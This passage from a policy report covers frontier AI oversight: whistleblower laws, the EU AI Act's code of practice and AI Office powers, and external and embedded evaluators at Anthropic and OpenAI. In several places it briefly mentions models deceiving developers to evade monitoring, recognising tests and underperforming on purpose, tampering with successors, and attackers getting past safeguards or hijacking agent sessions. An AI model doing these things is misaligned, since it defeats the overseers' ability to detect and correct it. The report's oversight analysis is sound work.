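The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close most of these gaps in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's requirement that the danger be catastrophic. According to AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would stop companies from using agreements signed beforehand to force disputes into arbitration. All three people in the example could therefore use it, including the engineer who warned about a lawful release.

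The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that, under the bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, back pay and compensation.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). By early December, neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment appeared to have become law.

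Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to also protect unpaid testers, state expressly that taking away an employee's equity counts as retaliation, and ban agreements that silence staff. The bill would make such an agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee who did not know this might still obey it. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule already prohibits companies from imposing such agreements, and the commission won an $18 million penalty in one case. SB 53 has a similar ban for covered employees, but much smaller fines.

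### No public case under SB 53 yet

As of early December 2026, no disclosure or retaliation claim under SB 53's whistleblower rules appeared to be public, though employees may have made confidential reports. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed.

The closest public case relies on older law. Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner SpaceX in June 2026 for firing him after he raised safety concerns. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim had warned that xAI's chatbot Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that it discriminated against some racial groups. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and an xAI cofounder, told him "AI safety is useless" and fired him on 15 September 2025,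 days before Kim was due to present his work to the leadership. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

xAI fired Kim before SB 53 became law. His lawyers therefore rely on section 1102.5 and other existing laws, and have to connect his warnings to suspected violations, including of a federal law on weapons information. SB 53 might have made the part about biological weapons easier. Kim had moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025 and helped collect data on catastrophic risks, so he would probably have been a covered employee. His complaints about racial bias would still have depended on the older law. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to keep his equity from vesting, much like the financial threat Kokotajlo had faced at OpenAI.

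In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied firing her for this and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, SB 53 would help her only if she had reported a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules, and child safety concerns are usually neither.

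## The EU code of practice and the AI Office's powers

The European Union regulates frontier AI models through a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. As under SB 53, companies write their own safety frameworks. But the code also describes who inside a company should be responsible for risk, and signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office their reasons for releasing a model. The AI Office gained formal enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

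### Binding duties and a voluntary way to meet them

The act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many different tasks and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. According to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*, it must also assess and reduce systemic risks, attack the model to find its weaknesses, protect it against hackers and report serious incidents.

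These duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

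The act leaves out details such as how many tests are enough and who should review the results. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, and published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns only those with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

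A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the act. In return, it gets less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Fines are for breaches of the act, so breaking the code is not an offence in itself. But a signatory that ignored the code would have to convince the AI Office that it had met its legal duties another way.

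### A chief risk officer without a veto

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A signatory that adopts this structure is presumed to have met the requirement, but it can organise itself differently.

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
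| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the research or products that create it |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the system works |

The third role matters most in a dispute over a release. An executive who has promised customers a new model has a reason to interpret its test results favorably, so the code assigns the checking to someone who isn't responsible for the release. This separation is only partial, because the code gives the chief risk officer no veto and no protected term. The CEO may still appoint the officer, set their pay and overrule them.

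Unlike SB 53, the code also covers resources. Management bodies must oversee the allocation of enough staff, money, information and computing power to those who hold the four roles. This could help with the SSC's apparent lack of dedicated staff. If OpenAI has given the SSC the oversight role under the code, the AI Office can ask who works for the committee and whether it has enough staff.

The code is more specific about support for evaluation teams, which should have engineers, computing power, time and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The number is an example and not a minimum, but a safety team that management has given one week can cite it.

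The rules on risk culture are much less strict. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists some signs of one: staff can challenge decisions, aren't given incentives to take excessive risks, and say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another sign is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities, which matters most where the whistleblower laws described earlier don't apply. These are only examples, so a company could lack several and still argue that it complied.

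### What the AI Office receives

A signatory's framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it internally.

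Under the code, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It chooses the criteria itself, but must justify them and include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as whether its tests revealed everything the model can do. Because of this margin, staff in a case like Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests could argue that the uncertainty itself counts against release. They could raise that objection under SB 53 only if the company's framework happened to address such uncertainty.

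When the company releases the model, it owes the AI Office a Model Report. This contains:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
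- reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- the safeguards, their limitations, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

Only national security laws can justify redactions. California's law, by contrast, requires only summaries.

The weakness is that the AI Office may have no chance to read the report before the model goes on the market, because the report isn't due until then. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report, including the detailed test results, up to 15 business days (three weeks) later, provided that it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

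Companies must update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident. But they don't have to submit one for a model that never goes on the market. If a company uses a powerful model only for internal research, the AI Office would have to learn about it from the company's framework, its notification, or the plans described in reports on other models.

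### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

Signatories must run their own tests and also have independent outsiders evaluate each systemic risk. An evaluator may not depend on the company financially or operationally, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The company must provide adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission.

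The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must not create a materially different route to harm. This spares companies from repeating work on small updates. A new model that is clearly more capable than the company's earlier ones should not qualify, though the company is the first to judge whether it does.

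A company can also go without outsiders if it searched early but failed to appoint any qualified ones, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain itself in the Model Report. The exception is reasonable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. But a company in a hurry could set demanding terms and report that nobody suitable had accepted them.

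After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If safety staff raise a concern before release and are overruled, an outsider may therefore publish the same concern a few months later.

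### Faster incident reports than California's

The time a company has to report a serious incident depends on the harm. The period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
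| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report must cover the chain of events and what the company is doing in response, but the root cause analysis can come later.

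The code covers some events that California's SB 53 leaves out, such as the theft of a model's weights when nobody is hurt. SB 53 can require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around internal monitoring, whereas the code would probably treat such deception as a near miss if no harm followed. A near miss does not require an incident report, but it can oblige the company to review its framework or update a Model Report.

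### If a company overrules its chief risk officer

Suppose a signatory's chief risk officer advises against releasing a model because tests suggest it can evade monitoring. The CEO decides the risk is acceptable and releases the model anyway.

The CEO has probably not broken the code by overruling the officer, because the code requires the company to determine that the risks are acceptable but does not specify who decides. Overruling the officer would clearly break the company's own framework only if the framework required the officer's consent. The company would then have to record the breach in its next framework review, which could be up to a year away unless the breach was serious enough to trigger an earlier one. The code does not expressly require the company to send that review to the AI Office.

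The Model Report is more promising, because it must describe how the company decided to proceed. The code requires the company to say whether outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision, but it has no similar rule for internal objections. A company could therefore write that its leadership approved the release after reviewing all the assessments, without mentioning that anyone inside had objected. The AI Office could reply that this leaves out the most important fact about the decision, but only if it suspected that something was missing. It would have a good argument, since the code calls for its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose.

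The AI Office would also receive the test results, so its experts might reach the same conclusion as the chief risk officer without learning that the officer had objected.

The AI Office could ask after every release whether anyone responsible for monitoring or assurance had advised against it, which would give it a much better chance of finding out. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and provide this information on request. The AI Office can also make a formal request under the act, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. A CEO who expected the question might take such advice more seriously.

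Without such a question, the AI Office would probably learn of the dispute only from an employee, a director or an outside evaluator, and most likely after the release.

### Who signed, and why others refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list.

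Refusing to sign doesn't remove any duty under the act, but it changes how a company proves that it has complied. xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do the same for safety. Meta therefore hasn't promised to separate risk monitoring from product development, send Model Reports in the code's format or report a cyberattack within five days. Meta's safety staff can still appeal to the act, but the act's general wording gives them fewer specific requirements to cite. Under the act, the Commission also considers commitments made in a code when it sets a fine.

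Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. He had a point about the detail, since the code mentions a chief risk officer, which the act does not, and its requirement for outside evaluators is stricter than the act's general duty to test. In a statement on the day of publication, the experts who led the drafting had described the safety chapter as one way of complying with the act. The code also lets signatories use other methods if they can show that these are at least as safe.

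Google signed, but warned that the act and the code could slow down approvals and expose trade secrets. Trade secrets are fairly well protected, because EU law requires the AI Office to keep the reports confidential and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. The worry about approvals is harder to understand for the safety chapter, because a signatory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it objected mainly to the rules outside it, especially those on copyright.

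The drafters largely agreed with a common industry complaint that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover too many models. They had assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that as training runs grew, the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to show that their model should not be covered. Either change would also help the AI Office, which could otherwise spend much of its time on models that pose little danger.

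### The powers that began in August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can also impose fines.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Evaluators can get every level of access that the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also appoint outside experts, but must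 consider whether they have had a contract with the company, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This check protects the experts' independence, but it may make the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint, because AI companies are among their main clients.

The same regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a release. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which may include barring a company from making a model available on the market. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the company has broken the act.

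This is still far from licensing, because the release goes ahead unless the Commission acts. Before the release, the AI Office will normally know about the model and have the company's framework, but it may not have the test results. A company could also challenge such an order in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under articles of the act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and judges might doubt whether those articles let it give itself the power to block a model.

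Accounts differ on whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can, but according to The Next Web's later article on GPT-6 Astra, the power begins when the model reaches the market. The later account fits the act's scope better, because the act's rules apply to companies that place models on the market.

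### A fine of up to $1.5 billion

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, this comes to:

$50 billion × 0.03 = $1.5 billion

The fixed amount of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A fine of $1.5 billion would equal about 11 days of the company's revenue, or 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about the same as that company's, but its maximum fine would probably be lower, because the act uses turnover in the previous financial year, when OpenAI was smaller.

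Such a fine could easily cost more than delaying a model by a few weeks, so unlike California's penalty it might change a CEO's mind. But it would come slowly, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the evidence and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has up to five years after the conduct to impose the fine. An executive who expects to win the market with this year's model may not worry much about a fine several years away.

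### Requests for information, but no public order

By early December 2026, the AI Office's only publicly known formal steps against developers of frontier models were requests for information. It did not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of a model, an order to reduce a risk, a withdrawal or a fine.

This fits the approach the European Commission had announced. It described "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff discuss problems with a company, as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where the talks are not enough. The dialogues had already been going on for a year, and the Commission expected them to continue and perhaps intensify.

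The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to manage that risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

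*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used among the subjects of the requests. The question about external evaluation could help safety staff who want outsiders to check a worrying result. None of the publicly described questions concerned how a company handles disagreement between its risk staff and its CEO.

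Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over that summer's hacking incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office's power to insist on a better answer is an improvement over the voluntary arrangement.

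The Commission has also begun to mention its stronger powers in public. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

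### The 2026 amendments and the shortage of staff

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known change postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in regulated products, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change did not delay the AI Office's powers over frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, explained that the postponement would not directly affect them.

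The amendments did widen the AI Office's authority over products built on those models. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a product safety authority over these systems, including on-site inspections and penalties that accumulate until the company complies. Inspectors could therefore enter a company's offices to investigate its chatbot, while the rules for the model itself rely on requests for documents and access.

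The AI Office's larger role will be hard to fill without more staff. Shortly before the enforcement powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The code's drafters had called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 for the act as a whole. They had also praised the UK's AI Security Institute for using high salaries and quick hiring to recruit experts from leading AI companies, and worried that such experts would otherwise choose the institute over the AI Office. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

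The AI Office has some outside help. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models and whether people will still be able to monitor more advanced ones. These experts can help the AI Office recognise a dangerous test result, but its own staff still have to read the Model Reports, which may reach them only on the day a model is released. The amended law calls for the Commission to give the AI Office "adequate" resources, including permanent technical experts, but sets no number.

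## Testing agreements and evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office can demand access to a model, but outsiders have so far tested frontier models mostly by invitation. Government institutes and private evaluators sign agreements with the companies, often receive a model before its release, and tell the company what they find. Since 2026, some evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Findings from these institutes and evaluators can strengthen a safety team's case against management, but none of these testers can stop a release.

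### Two institutes change their names

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, which had tested a Claude model before its release that June. NIST announced no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that withheld a model.

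Both institutes got new names in 2025. In February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse and announced an agreement with Anthropic, though this agreement was about using AI to help the economy grow. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start.

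The American change was more political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

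Both institutes still test for dangers from weapons and hacking, so safety teams worried about those lost little from these changes. The changes matter more to teams worried that a model might escape its developer's control, because that risk is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

CAISI expanded its testing after it was renamed. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The following month, a presidential order added a voluntary framework for access to models before their release.

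### A test from start to finish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a company arranges a test by a private evaluator. The evaluator first signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then provides some of its own test results and an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its reasoning model o3, including the US and UK institutes, received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for release.

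Outside evaluators tested how well GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive people, get around oversight, plan laboratory experiments and hack. Those who tested hacking and biology used versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Reading it can reveal that a model has recognised a test and is deliberately doing badly.

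CAISI works in a similar way. Companies often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing on classified premises, and experts from other parts of government may take part. This gives CAISI an advantage over private evaluators, because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is secret.

Neither NIST nor OpenAI has announced a minimum number of days for such tests, so a company that is late with a model can shorten the outside test to keep its launch date. The nearest thing to a standard is the European code's example of 20 business days.

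Private evaluators report to OpenAI, which often summarises their results in the model's system card. They need written approval to publish a fuller account. OpenAI says it reviews these accounts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by several groups. But under the contract excerpts it published, anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential. The excerpts allow disclosures required by law or a court, but contain no exception for voluntarily warning an official. SB 53's whistleblower rules usually don't protect outside testers either.

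OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some testers decline the money. The company's leadership considers the test results along with other evidence about the model when deciding whether to release it. Government testers have no more say in that decision than private ones.

### What the published tests changed

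The two institutes' first joint test covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Before the release, the institutes measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, compared it with other models, and tested its safeguards by attacking them. The American testers got past the safeguards built into the model in most cases. The institutes published their report about four weeks after the release.

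OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI, in a later exercise, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of manipulating the model could have taken over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but found the flaws in the version already on the market.

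Outsiders can also check a company's methods without repeating its experiments. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to see how far a malicious user could get. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the method and results over several weeks. They found gaps, and OpenAI changed the final procedure. It also published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others. Review before release was important because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

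The most critical of these reviews concerned Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to additional private material and concluded that the evidence did not support the argument (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the company had overlooked the danger that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

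METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published its original review alongside an updated one. A member of Anthropic's staff might have found the same faults, but would probably have had more trouble getting the criticism published than an outside reviewer did.

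All of these fixes were easier for the companies to accept than a delay would have been. A company loses little by repairing a security flaw or rewriting a report, and its managers would usually want to do so anyway. None of the four exercises shows what happens when an outside tester recommends holding back a model that management wants to release.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

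Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made the case for moving evaluators into the companies. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gave three reasons why a test shortly before release comes too late or reveals too little:

- A model can do serious damage while the company is using it internally, for instance by tampering with its successor.
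- Safety depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff react to an alarm.
- A model may recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently.

The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation, illustrates the first reason.

METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. But the companies kept a say over what METR could disclose, and a company could drop out without the public hearing of it.

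In September 2026, after the attack, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord that, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), commits signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That wording lets signatories choose how much an evaluator sees.

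### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

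METR published its first results from this deeper access on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

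They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Faster progress gives a safety team less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also covers this danger, as Anthropic had described it in its August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with the company on an important point: it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Karnofsky had described pressure to find models below such thresholds, so a second opinion from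 someone who has seen the private data is useful.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

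Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. A week later, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the race that METR was measuring. But it does not fully explain why the committee couldn't read the evidence in confidence.

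### Four narrower arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Each of the four organisations has its own task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Another exercise, on OpenAI's monitors, is planned.
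- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

The Goodfire arrangement looks more like technical help than an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the arrangement to contract work and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

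The terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Set separately for each task; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories of information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
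| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, apart from free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| End | Promised as "ongoing" | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle an unreleased model, though it gives the company some influence over who does the assessment.

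Other researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that nobody has set standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

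### What an overruled safety team could gain

An engineer at OpenAI who believes a model can evade the company's monitors now has someone from Apollo nearby who is investigating the same question. But unless OpenAI has approved the engineer for such conversations, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. That would discourage anyone who wanted to keep their name from management.

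If the engineer does talk to Apollo, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours but still gives the engineer some leverage, because a published refusal would look bad.

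Transluce has more direct access to a body with power, the SSC, which can halt a release. It will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring it disputes over access or redactions. This could partly make up for the committee's apparent lack of staff, because Kolter and his colleagues would no longer have to rely only on what OpenAI's management and employees told them about the tests.

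The first pilot may come too late to affect many decisions. Transluce planned to start in early December and stay for six weeks, so its full findings are unlikely before mid-January 2027. Its agreement does not require OpenAI to hold a model back until the report is ready. If the findings concern a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the committee will learn of them, but Transluce won't make them public.

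The committee could change this by refusing to approve a release until it had read the evaluator's report. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decision, and METR has no comparable publicly known route to a body that can block a release.

### Bank examiners without a bank regulator

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners, who work inside large banks and see their internal records. The comparison fits the daily work, because an evaluator who sits near the staff can ask follow-up questions, notice what a report leaves out and learn which tests they trust.

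A bank examiner works for a public authority that can fine the bank or order it to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay also objects that METR has too few people for the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

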